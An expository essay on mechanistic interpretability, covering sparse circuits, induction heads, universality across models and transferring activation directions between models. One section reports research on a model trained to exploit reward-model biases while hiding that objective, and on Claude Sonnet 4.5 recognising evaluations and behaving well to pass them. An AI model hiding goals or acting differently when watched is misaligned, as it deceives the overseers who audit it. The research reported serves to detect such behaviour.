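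A rule passes if the places it picks out account for at least 75% of the weight's effect, all the other places for at most 25%, and it applies to no more than half of the text. These are the percentages of nonzero weights with a rule that passed:

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
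| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between sparse and dense models is more reliable than the percentages, which changed by up to about 30 points when a different language model wrote the rules. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. Still, they can reveal structure that a description of a whole unit would miss. One unit in Gao's model responds to numbers, and different weights into it mattered for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

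Even in a small model trained to be readable, about 85% of the nonzero weights have no simple rule that reliably holds on new text. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the method misses, because its rules refer mostly to neighbouring words and cannot express an idea such as "this phrase is about a person". Sparsity may also help some networks less than others. In a comparison of sparse and dense vision models, circuits in the sparse ones had about 2.5 times fewer edges, but their units and features were no easier to interpret.

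### How much understanding to seek

When Gao announced the sparse transformers in a forum post with the same title (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale. He pointed out that the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions presumably involve far more than two units and two attention channels. Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to understand such goals and principles.

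Gao thinks researchers should try to understand how models work internally. He compares studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing out a few values, which takes many experiments and can leave a programmer with a misleading picture. A proper debugger lets her see at once that several of her assumptions were wrong. Understanding the internals matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model behaves well but might be scheming. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from present ones, and people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

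Gao also thinks the field is making measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model identifies who receives something in a sentence. The circuit they described had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units, although it had to train a new model to do so. He hopes to build a fully readable model as capable as GPT-1, and to learn from it how to build one as capable as GPT-2.

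One reply to Gao is that no human could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Taking one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because being certain of an answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model would overturn it. If Gao would accept a good argument without certainty, it is unclear how his aim differs from that of more practical researchers. The objection seems right about certainty but weaker against grasping the whole system, which requires knowing only the relevant causal paths. Even then, someone has to establish which paths are relevant.

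Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that has stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recommends judging research by proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models. Success on these tasks would give them real reason to think they were closer to making advanced AI safe.

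This view came partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 studying. At first the team measured how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given score meant for understanding the model. Proxy tasks were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders work well when researchers have no idea what is going on and need hypotheses, but that simpler methods do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

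Nanda doesn't think safety depends on complete understanding. According to the summary of his 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, identifying 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time should help people manage, if other techniques fill the gaps.

A commenter on the team's post objects that nobody could have predicted the practical value of the greatest scientific discoveries. Newton and Darwin, for example, would have struggled to say how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from smaller steps. Nanda allows some exploration out of curiosity, but after about two weeks he wants an objective task to confirm that researchers have found something. Two weeks is long enough to discover a steering method, but it would have been a short time to work out how a network adds modulo 113.

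Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that mechanistic explanations will do what their supporters hope. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and they think it unlikely that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, the model could probably have been much smaller. They add that a compressed explanation leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

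Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite two earlier results. One method for highlighting the important parts of a picture gave almost the same results after researchers randomized layers of the network. A DeepMind team spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-weight model used for one task, but the explanation became less accurate when the format of the questions changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many units, which researchers can already use to make a model more honest or harder to attack.

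An explanation does not have to fit into a paragraph, though. Engineers understand the 6502 chip without thinking about all its transistors at once, because they can move from registers to gates when a question requires it. The argument about unusual cases is stronger, and the sparse transformers provide evidence for and against it. A short description of the bracket circuit was enough to predict unusual inputs on which the model fails. But many of Drori's circuits worked on the sentences used to find them and failed when both names had the same gender. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that defy simple description.

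*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes handing most of the work to AI. Researchers would train an assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, and would make it express its findings as a short list of concepts that people can inspect. The assistant might eventually understand the model completely, but its users would not unless they could draw their own conclusions from the concepts. Otherwise they would be taking the assistant's word, like the boy who believes the fire chief. The AI Safety Camp team wanted readable architectures so that people would not have to depend on such an assistant.

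### Searching a model for a hidden objective

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) that tested whether a partial understanding is enough to find something dangerous. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a separate model that scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then investigated the language model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

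Several teams found both the hidden objective and the biases. They relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the one team without the data failed. This supports the practical standard to some extent, because the successful teams identified a hidden objective without explaining the whole model. It is weaker evidence for studying a model's internals, because their success depended so much on the data. One failed team is too few to show that the task is impossible without the data. The result fits a remark by a member of the AI Safety Camp team, who expected much of the ability to predict a system to come from understanding its training data and not just its architecture.

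The experiment had a known answer, so the researchers could tell which teams had succeeded. A real audit has no known answer to check against, as Anthropic found when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well to pass them.

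Interpretability researchers at Anthropic used their access to the model's activations to make the tests informative again. According to Nanda, they compared the activations for a prompt like "you're in a test" with those for one like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in roughly 8% of cases.

Nanda considers this a prime example of useful interpretability and says that attempts at near-complete understanding contributed nothing to it. Hendrycks and Hiscott could also cite it in support of their view, since the method works on a broad pattern of activity rather than a circuit. But the subtraction only partly solved the problem, so 8% may not be the rate in ordinary use. A researcher who knows only that subtracting this pattern changes the result can't say how the model recognises a test, and would struggle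 to predict whether the same subtraction will still work on the next model, or on a test that the model recognises by some other clue.

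## One kind of attention head across many language models

Whether subtracting the signs of test awareness would work on a model other than Claude Sonnet 4.5 depends on how much the two networks have in common. Chris Olah and colleagues described three possibilities in 2020. Under the strongest form of the universality hypothesis, different networks learn the same features and circuits, so researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look up what they find. If networks mostly learn different ones, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models that are especially important to society and hope that these stop changing every year. The third possibility is that some lessons might carry over, while researchers would have to learn others again for each model.

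The cognitive scientist Sean Trott quotes this passage in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025). He thinks the field has no agreed way to decide which models a finding should cover. He defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, any of which could affect the circuits it learns. The models that researchers can study are also not a representative sample of possible models, because most were built for research or commercial purposes. Researchers also need to define what it means for two models to have the same circuit.

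### How an induction head works

Trott's main illustration is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied across 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a story has already mentioned "the Dursleys", which the model reads as the tokens "the", "D", "urs" and "leys", and the model has now reached a second "urs". Two attention heads work together:

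1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the token after it. The first "leys" now carries the information that "urs" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head looks for tokens that came after "urs". It attends to "leys" and makes "leys" a more likely continuation.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It can also mislead a model. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and models became worse at predicting "Potter" there after they formed induction heads.

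Olsson and colleagues tested for induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, so that knowledge of ordinary text could not help the model predict the next token. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the probability that the same token comes next.

In models with more than one layer, such heads form abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the models become much better at using earlier text to predict what comes next. Olsson's team measured this by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, at which point a model typically gives the 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the 50th.

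Models with one layer never form induction heads, because the second step needs the result of the first. The researchers tested this explanation by changing how each token's key is computed:

new key = s × (this token's key) + (1 − s) × (previous token's key)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. If s is 0.5, half of the key for "leys" comes from the key for "urs", so a single head can find "leys" by matching "urs". With this change, one-layer models did learn to make much better use of earlier text, and deeper models learned to do so sooner.

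In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads removed almost all of this ability. Olsson and colleagues did not run that experiment on their largest models, so the evidence that induction heads produce most of the ability in those models is only correlational. Trott notes that researchers still disagree about how directly the heads are involved.

### Five ways for two circuits to be the same

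A researcher might find that the first head in layer 3 of her model is an induction head. She can't expect the first head in layer 3 of another model to be one too, since the order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott borrows a solution from neurophysiology, where researchers compare cells by their connections, their activity over time and the genes they express. He proposes five kinds of correspondence between circuits:

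| Kind | What the two circuits share | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | They do the same job | Heads in models of many sizes pass the test |
| Position | They are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth | They tend to form at similar relative depths |
| Development | They appear at a similar point in training | They form early and abruptly |
| Relation | They interact with other parts in the same way | They work with a previous-token head |
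| Configuration | They occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations | Trott gives none |

Trott says that induction heads are all related to a previous-token head by definition. That was true of the original description, which came from two-layer models, but Olsson's test for larger models covers only what a head attends to and which token it promotes. A head could pass that test with help from a component other than a previous-token head, so the relation has to be checked in each model.

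Trott thinks two circuits probably need to correspond only in function to count as implementing the same function. Other correspondences give more ways to describe how the circuits are alike, and more reason for confidence when they agree. But whether two circuits have the same function depends on how finely someone describes it. The clock and the pizza have the same function if it is described as adding modulo 59, but not if it is described as adding without losing accuracy on numbers from opposite sides of the circle.

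### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott tested two of these correspondences, development and position, on heads that attend to the previous token. He used Pythia, a family of public language models, in four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Each size comes in nine versions, trained on the same data from different random seeds. He examined all 36 models at 16 checkpoints (copies saved during training), giving them sentences from ten English stories as input.

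His score for a head is its average attention from each token to the one before:

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and A(i, j) is the share of attention that token i gives to token j. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no predecessor. An invented head might divide its attention like this on a sentence of four tokens:

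| Current token | To "The" | To "cat" | To "sat" | To "down" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | | | |
| cat | **0.90** | 0.10 | | |
| sat | 0.15 | **0.80** | 0.05 | |
| down | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.70** | 0.10 |

Its score is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70)/3 = 0.80. A head that spread its attention evenly would score (0.50 + 0.33 + 0.25)/3 = 0.36 on this sentence but only 0.14 on a sentence of twenty tokens, so a moderate score on a short sentence means little.

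For each model and checkpoint, Trott took the highest score of any head. In all four model sizes, this score began to rise around step 1,000 of 143,000, after training on about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the number of training steps accounted for 95% of the variation across models and checkpoints. In larger models, the score began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher values.

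The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest models, they formed in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others, and their positions varied even more between models of different sizes. This result may depend partly on the measure. When Trott instead compared a head's attention to the previous token with its attention to the current one, he got similar results for development but not for position.

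The timing is impressively similar across models, though some of the statistics make it look more exact than it is. Over training, the scores of two versions of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and the average for versions of different sizes was 0.95. But any two curves that stay flat, rise once and level off at about the same time will be strongly correlated. Trott also used only 16 of the 154 checkpoints available for each model. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), he and Pamela Rivière used all 154 for the nine smallest models. They wanted to see whether heads that may help a model choose between two meanings of a word also appear at similar times and places.

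Trott acknowledges that he measured only where the heads attend. He didn't switch any of them off, so he can't say whether they do the same job in every model. He also chose a simple kind of head that should be useful to almost any language model, and compared models with the same training data. If findings did not generalise even here, they would be unlikely to generalise for more complicated circuits.

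### Training the same model fifty times

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) looked at every attention head instead of choosing one kind in advance. They trained small language models in 26 designs from different random starts, fifty times for each design with two, four or eight layers and five times for each design with twelve. For each head in one copy of a design, they found the head with the most similar attention on 100 prompts in the same layer of another copy, and averaged this similarity over the copies. A head scores 1 if every copy has an exact counterpart.

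In one eight-layer design, the average score was about 1.0 for heads in the first layer but only about 0.70 for those in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models. Letting a head match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly, so the heads had not simply moved to another layer.

Even heads with a similarity of 0.70 may be less alike than that number suggests. The measure is the cosine of the angle between two tables of attention like the one above, whose entries are never negative. The first token can attend only to itself, so all heads agree there. A perfect previous-token head and one that spreads its attention evenly do quite different things, yet their similarity is 0.72 on four tokens and 0.42 on twenty. Bali's team found that stability fell sharply as prompts got longer, perhaps partly because short prompts hide such differences.

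Trott's and Bali's results are compatible, because every copy of a model may develop a previous-token head at the expected point in training while many of its other heads have no close counterpart in other copies. Researchers who study the circuits that are easiest to recognise, such as induction heads, may therefore overestimate universality. The unstable heads, those without close counterparts, matter because in deeper layers they tended to influence the model more than the stable heads in the same layer.

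Universality also depends partly on how engineers train a model. Copies resembled one another much more when Bali and colleagues used weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights during training. They add that such choices may not appreciably affect a model's performance. A developer who wanted findings about one version of a model to apply to the next could consider this when choosing how to train it, much as Gao's team set most weights to zero to make circuits smaller.

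Models can also be alike at a coarse level but differ in detail. The lists of numbers passed between layers were much more stable than the individual heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) likewise found very similar large-scale structure in four training runs, but noted some tension between wanting universality and wanting to detect meaningful differences between runs.

### Does understanding one system require generality?

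If only one model had an induction head, an account of it would reveal little about language models in general. Philosophers of science disagree about whether the account would also be a worse explanation of that one model.

Philip Kitcher thinks that science advances understanding by deriving descriptions of many phenomena "using the same patterns of derivation again and again" (quoted in Hitchcock and Woodward 2003, *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*). On this view, an account of induction heads that applies to 34 transformers is better than one that applies to only one, because the same pattern of reasoning covers more cases and leaves fewer facts that people just have to accept.

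Robert Batterman and Collin Rice give a different reason to look at many systems. In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), they discuss highly simplified models that can explain the behaviour of real systems they hardly resemble. One of these represents a fluid as particles that jump between points on a grid and collide according to a few rules. No real fluid is like this, but the model reproduces how fluids flow on a large scale. Batterman and Rice think the model explains this flow because scientists can show why the details that distinguish one fluid from another make no difference to the flow. They deny that it explains the flow because of features it shares with water or air.

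Studying one transformer cannot provide this kind of explanation. Someone could trace a previous-token head in a single Pythia model through every weight and still not know why the other 35 models developed one too. Trott suggests that these heads form partly because knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one, which is what the models are trained to do. A complete explanation would also show why the starting weights hardly affect whether such a head forms. Critics of Batterman and Rice reply that a simplified model can explain something even if no one has answered such questions. That seems right for explaining what one model does, but not for explaining why so many models are alike.

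Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward argue that the depth of an explanation comes from knowing how a system would behave if its own properties were different, and has little to do with how many other systems the explanation covers. They compare two imaginary neural circuits, one found in animals as different as snails and humans and the other in a single species of snail. If scientists can predict the effects of the same range of changes to each circuit, the two explanations are equally deep, even though the first applies to more animals.

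Their example of falling objects shows what does add depth. Near the earth's surface, an object falls a distance of h metres in t seconds according to Galileo's law, h = 4.9t², so a fall of 44.1 metres takes 3 seconds. Combining this with a law about gases would give a law that covers more things but explains the fall no better. Newton's laws do explain it better, because they replace 4.9 with quantities that could have been different:

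h = (GM/2r²) t²

Here G is a constant, and M and r are the earth's mass and radius. Someone who knows this can work out that if the earth had the same radius but twice the mass, the fall would take 2.1 seconds.

Hitchcock and Woodward also think Kitcher's view has trouble with degrees of depth. Suppose a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills don't explain this, and Kitcher's reason is that an explanation based on his sex belongs to a more unified set. But if an explanation fails whenever a rival is more unified, then Galileo's law doesn't explain anything either, because Newton's laws are more unified. Most people would say Galileo's law gives a real but shallower explanation.

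Their view gives a better account of what it takes to understand one network. Suppose one researcher knows only that fifty models have a head that attends to the previous token, while another has studied a single model and can predict what it will write if she switches that head off or changes an earlier word. The second researcher understands her model better, even if no other model works the same way. A safety team responsible for one widely used chatbot would need the second researcher's kind of knowledge.

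Hitchcock and Woodward's distinction is harder to apply to neural networks than to snails, because whether a Pythia model trained from a different seed counts as another system depends on the question. It does if we ask why one trained model wrote a particular word, and the other model's heads are then irrelevant. But if we ask why training produced a previous-token head, the starting weights are among the things that could have been different, so a new seed is a change to the same system. Trott's 36 models then provide the kind of information that Hitchcock and Woodward ask for. With other starting weights, the head would still have appeared near step 1,000, though perhaps in another layer.

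### Understanding how networks learn

Some researchers think people should try to understand training. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) ask why a trained network is so much harder to understand than the program that produces it. A network that learns to recognise objects takes fewer than 100 lines of code, and students learn what each line does and can adapt it to new problems. But after training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog.

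Lillicrap and Kording think the difference is that the code is compact and the trained network is not. Three rules are enough to never lose at noughts and crosses, even though 255,168 different games are possible. Nobody has found a short set of rules that plays Go well, and they expect a network that does to be about as complicated as the game. The same applies to recognising objects, because a network has to store many facts that nobody could deduce from a principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them.

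They conclude that, for building or changing such a system, it is more useful to know the architecture, learning rule and objective than the weights. This knowledge also transfers easily, because the same training code can produce a thousand different networks. But it doesn't explain how a trained network recognises a cat, just as knowing that a model was trained on French text doesn't explain how it writes French.

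Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compactness also has a limit, because a network may need millions of weights to store information about balloons and still contain some mechanisms that people can describe briefly. The induction head is one such mechanism, with a rule that fits in a sentence and works for any pair of tokens. Lillicrap and Kording allow that people may one day understand trained networks, and that there may be a useful language for describing them at a level between the code and the weights.

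Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are more ambitious about training. Understanding the code does not tell anyone what it will produce, and in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* they argue that a mathematical theory capable of predicting this is beginning to emerge. They call it learning mechanics. Training repeats a simple step:

new weights = old weights − step size × slope of the loss

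For a network with a single weight w and a loss of (w − 3)², the slope is 2(w − 3). If w starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, w moves to 0.6 and then to 1.08, and each step closes 20% of the remaining distance to 3. With a step size of 1, w would jump between 0 and 6 forever. Anyone who works this out can predict the whole course of training without running it. Real networks have so many interacting weights that such calculations quickly become impossible. Simon and colleagues therefore say that the main obstacle is complexity, since nothing about the process is hidden.

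Simon and colleagues point to simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, simple laws that relate a model's performance to its size and data, and behaviour that recurs across very different systems. One result already supports transfer by letting engineers choose some training settings on a small model and use them on a large one. The theory would also help with the AI Safety Camp team's goal of predicting what a larger system will learn before training it. But Simon and colleagues admit that engineers still find most of their methods by trial and error and make little use of theory in their daily work.

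The theory they expect would mostly describe averages and totals, such as a model's overall loss. They compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other. They say the theory should leave out most details, because a map as detailed as the world would be useless. Trott's results suggest that the position of previous-token heads may be one such detail, since it was much less regular than their timing. A good theory of training might predict that a new Pythia model will develop such a head after about 2 billion tokens, but a researcher who wanted to switch that head off would still have to search the trained network for it.

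## Moving interpretability tools between language models

A researcher who has found something useful inside one language model may not have to search the next one from scratch. Many interpretability tools are directions, lists of numbers that researchers can compare with a model's activations or add to them. Anthropic's researchers, for example, subtracted a direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that the model no longer behaved as if it were being tested. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a direction from one model still works in another.

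One of their tools picks out correct answers. They start with 50 multiple-choice questions whose answers they know. For each question, they take the model's activations after it reads the right answer and subtract the average of its activations after the wrong ones. The direction is the average of these differences. To answer a new question, they score each option by how far its activations point that way:

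score = direction · activations

If the direction were (0.8, −0.6), an option with activations (3, 1) would score 1.8 and one with activations (1, 2) would score −0.4, so the tool would choose the first.

### Fitting a map between two models

The direction is useless in a second model as it stands, because the two models use lists of different lengths and the numbers have no common meaning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore run the same prompts through both models and fit a linear map that predicts the second model's activations from the first's:

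predicted target activations = (source activations − source average) × W + target average

The source is the model the tool comes from, and the target is the model it goes to. A map, stored as a table of weights W, predicts the target's activations from the source's. The researchers fit it with ridge regression, which keeps the squared prediction errors small while a penalty λ discourages large weights. The prompts used for fitting have no labels marking correct answers. The researchers then pass the activations that defined the source's direction through the map and rebuild the direction from the results.

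They used 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model can be the source for ten others, which makes 110 ordered pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the effect of the target's own tool the carried tool reproduced:

R = (carried − baseline) / (native − baseline)

On ARC, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B has a baseline accuracy of 64% when it chooses the option it assigns the highest probability. Its own correctness direction, the native tool, raises this to 85%. If a carried direction reached, for illustration, 82%, its recovery R would be (82 − 64)/(85 − 64) = 0.86. Picking one of the four options at random would give 25% accuracy and an R of −1.86. Random directions did about as badly on ARC, with an average R of −1.50.

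The results depended on which prompts the researchers used to fit the map. TruthfulQA, the other test, contains questions about common misconceptions.

| Prompts used to fit the map | ARC recovery | ARC coverage | TruthfulQA recovery | TruthfulQA coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems only | −65% | 0.31 | 15% | 0.32 |
| 5,400 general questions | 16% | 0.58 | 77% | 0.64 |
| General questions, plus questions with answers from other datasets | 73% | 0.77 | 82% | 0.73 |
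| General questions, plus questions with answers from the same datasets | 88% | 0.83 | 98% | 0.93 |

The TruthfulQA averages cover all 110 pairs. The ARC averages leave out two small target models because their own directions gave little or no improvement to recover. The 16% figure is uncertain, with an interval from −23% to 46%.

Two other tools also transferred better when the map was fitted on relevant text. A direction that tells positive reviews from negative ones was 82% accurate with the general map and 90% accurate after the researchers added unlabelled reviews, which matched the target models' own directions. A direction that makes a model decline requests recovered 54% of its effect with the general map and 102% after they added suitable prompts, while random directions recovered about 1%.

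Transferring an interpretability tool to a new model is most useful when nobody has labelled examples for that model. On ARC, a transferred direction performs about as well as one built in the target model from about 25 labelled questions. With 200 labelled questions, the direction built in the target model did better.

### What the map has to cover

The general questions helped little on ARC, even though 600 of them came from it, because they didn't include possible answers. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, and the map had hardly any data on how activations change from one answer to another.

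For example, suppose each model's activation is a single number and the target's is always twice the source's, so the right value of W is 2. If the prompts give source values of −1 and 1 and the penalty is 0.5, ridge regression gives W = 4/(2 + 0.5) = 1.6. If they give only −0.1 and 0.1, it gives 0.04/(0.02 + 0.5), or about 0.08. The relation between the models is the same both times, but the penalty shrinks W nearly to zero in the second case because the source values vary so little.

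The map keeps a share s/(s + λ) of each part of a tool, where s measures how much the training activations vary in that part's direction. The coverage score c is the length of what the map keeps divided by the length of the whole tool. For a tool (0.6, 0.8), if the map keeps 99% of the first part and 4% of the second, c is about 0.6. Training on prompts whose activations also vary in the second part's direction can raise c to 0.99.

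Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the two models correspond linearly on the prompts involved, the expected angle θ between the carried and native tools satisfies:

sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

Here κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. When κ = 1, which is the best case, the angle is below about 6° at a coverage of 0.995 but can be as large as 55° at a coverage of 0.58.

Across more than 16,000 runs, coverage correlated with recovery at about 0.7 for correctness and refusal and 0.45 for sentiment. But similar coverage can correspond to very different recovery for different tools. Recovery was 54% for the refusal direction at a coverage of 0.88, and 88% on ARC at 0.83. The score also generally doesn't show which source to choose for a given target. It is most useful as a warning that a particular map lacks the right data.

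Coverage also explains why maps between models failed on unfamiliar subjects in earlier work by some of the same researchers. A map fitted on one of nine subjects and tested on another usually predicted worse than the second subject's average would have. A single map fitted on all nine did nearly as well on each subject as a map fitted on that subject alone.

### When random directions work too

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, got a much less encouraging result. Syed trained four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code, after which they often put code into answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting a model's average activations before this training from its average activations afterward gives a direction. Removing this direction from the Qwen model's activations by subtraction lowered the number of answers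 containing code from 70 to 32 out of 115, while subtracting random directions of the same length changed almost nothing.

Syed then used ridge regression to transfer the directions between models. In six of the twelve ordered pairs, the transferred direction reduced the unwanted code, and Gemma's direction brought Qwen's count down from 70 to 27. But in all six, at least one control direction that had nothing to do with insecure code produced half the reduction or more.

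Coverage may explain part of this. Syed fitted the maps on "aligned activations" from the same 115 prompts. If that means activations from before the insecure-code training, the maps were fitted without examples of the change they were supposed to transfer, and on Armstrong's account they would transfer it badly. The phrase could also mean that Syed paired the activations prompt by prompt. Nobody has published a coverage score for these maps.

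Poor coverage would explain why the carried directions were no more specific than random ones, but not why the random ones worked. They may have worked because almost any disturbance can stop a model from adding code, whereas making it decline a harmless request takes a more specific change. The strength of the intervention may also matter. Armstrong and colleagues applied every direction at the strength of the target's own, while Syed matched the controls to the carried direction, which the map may have lengthened. Rerunning Syed's experiment with broader prompts and a fixed strength would help separate these explanations.

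### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea that different models might have matching internals. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the work began in early 2023, when it was clear that larger models did better at many tasks but unclear why. Huh and colleagues argued that as vision and language models grow, they become more alike in which inputs they represent as close together. They proposed that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and named the hypothesis after Plato's ideal forms.

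Much of the evidence came from neighbour overlap. If one model's two nearest neighbours for a picture of a dog are a wolf and a fox, and another's are a wolf and a cat, the overlap is one half. Other measures compare all the distances at once.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on measures of representational similarity for reasons unrelated to convergence. Larger models tend to represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which raises chance similarity when there are few inputs. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the best match, which for models with 30 and 40 layers is the best of 1,200 comparisons. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model and measured how high the scores went by chance.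 After this correction, most of the evidence that models agree about the distances between all inputs disappeared, but they still agreed about which inputs are near neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Researchers have since disputed that revision too. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two other studies. One, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of inputs, and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to a change of scale, since the ten nearest of 1,000 pictures are the closest 1%, but the ten nearest of 100,000 are the closest 0.01%. The other, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), separates the relations between inputs from the distances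 between them, and concludes that models converge on the relations.

Shi and colleagues also show that Gröger's correction can remove a trend because it applies to the best match over all layers. At fixed layers, the trend across language models kept its direction. They conclude that convergence across all distances "remains open". Even *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, finds no consensus on what models are converging to.

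Tool transfer does not depend on how this dispute ends, because a linear map can connect two models even if the distances between inputs differ between them. Suppose three inputs sit at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1.5) in one model, and a second model doubles the second number. The first input's nearest neighbour is then the second input instead of the third, but a linear map still converts one model's activations into the other's perfectly. Armstrong and colleagues prefer to describe convergence as agreement within the regions that a map was fitted on.

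### Shared information that models may not use

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked whether models with similar activations also reason alike. They gave 800 problems to 14 language models, and later to two larger ones. Their main measure, centred kernel alignment, takes the pattern of similarities between inputs in one model's activations and compares it with the pattern in another's. It is 1 when the two patterns match apart from scale, and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

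They divided each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models was 0.875 before this decision point and 0.274 after it. They infer that findings about how models process their input, such as induction heads, should carry over to other models, while findings about reasoning in later layers probably won't.

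Armstrong's correctness direction worked well three-quarters of the way through the models, which seems to contradict this. Coverage explains part of the conflict, because similarity can be low when one model's activations are a stretched version of the other's, and a map with enough data can undo the stretching. But coverage doesn't explain why the two teams measured such different similarities. Armstrong and colleagues found 0.84 at three-quarters depth and 0.76 at the final layer, and Usama and Chang report 0.917 for deep layers in a separate comparison. The 0.274 figure may therefore depend heavily on how they divided the layers.

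High similarity between models is weak evidence that they have learned the same things. Usama and Chang found higher similarity between untrained models, whose weights are random (0.864), than between trained ones (0.612). Trained models were also more similar on problems most of them got wrong than on problems most got right, except in mathematics, where the reverse was true.

A classifier trained on one model to predict whether it would answer correctly was 66% accurate on other models, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. The paper's most important result for tools is that removing the activity the classifier relied on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, depending on the problems used. The models apparently contained information about correctness that mostly didn't affect their answers.

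This classifier predicts whether a model will succeed, while Armstrong's direction ranks possible answers, but the same doubt applies to both. Armstrong and colleagues used the correctness direction only to read activations, never to change an answer, so they have not shown that either the source model or the target model uses this information.

### Does a carried tool show understanding?

Suppose a researcher transfers the correctness direction from a Llama model to a Gemma model, and it works almost as well as Gemma's own. She has met the second proposed standard, in that something she got from one model is useful on another. But she is like a mechanic who plugs a fault reader into an unfamiliar car through an adaptor, and who may correctly learn that the engine is misfiring without knowing how it works. The mechanic in the earlier example could predict what would happen if a part changed,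 but the researcher cannot do this for either model.

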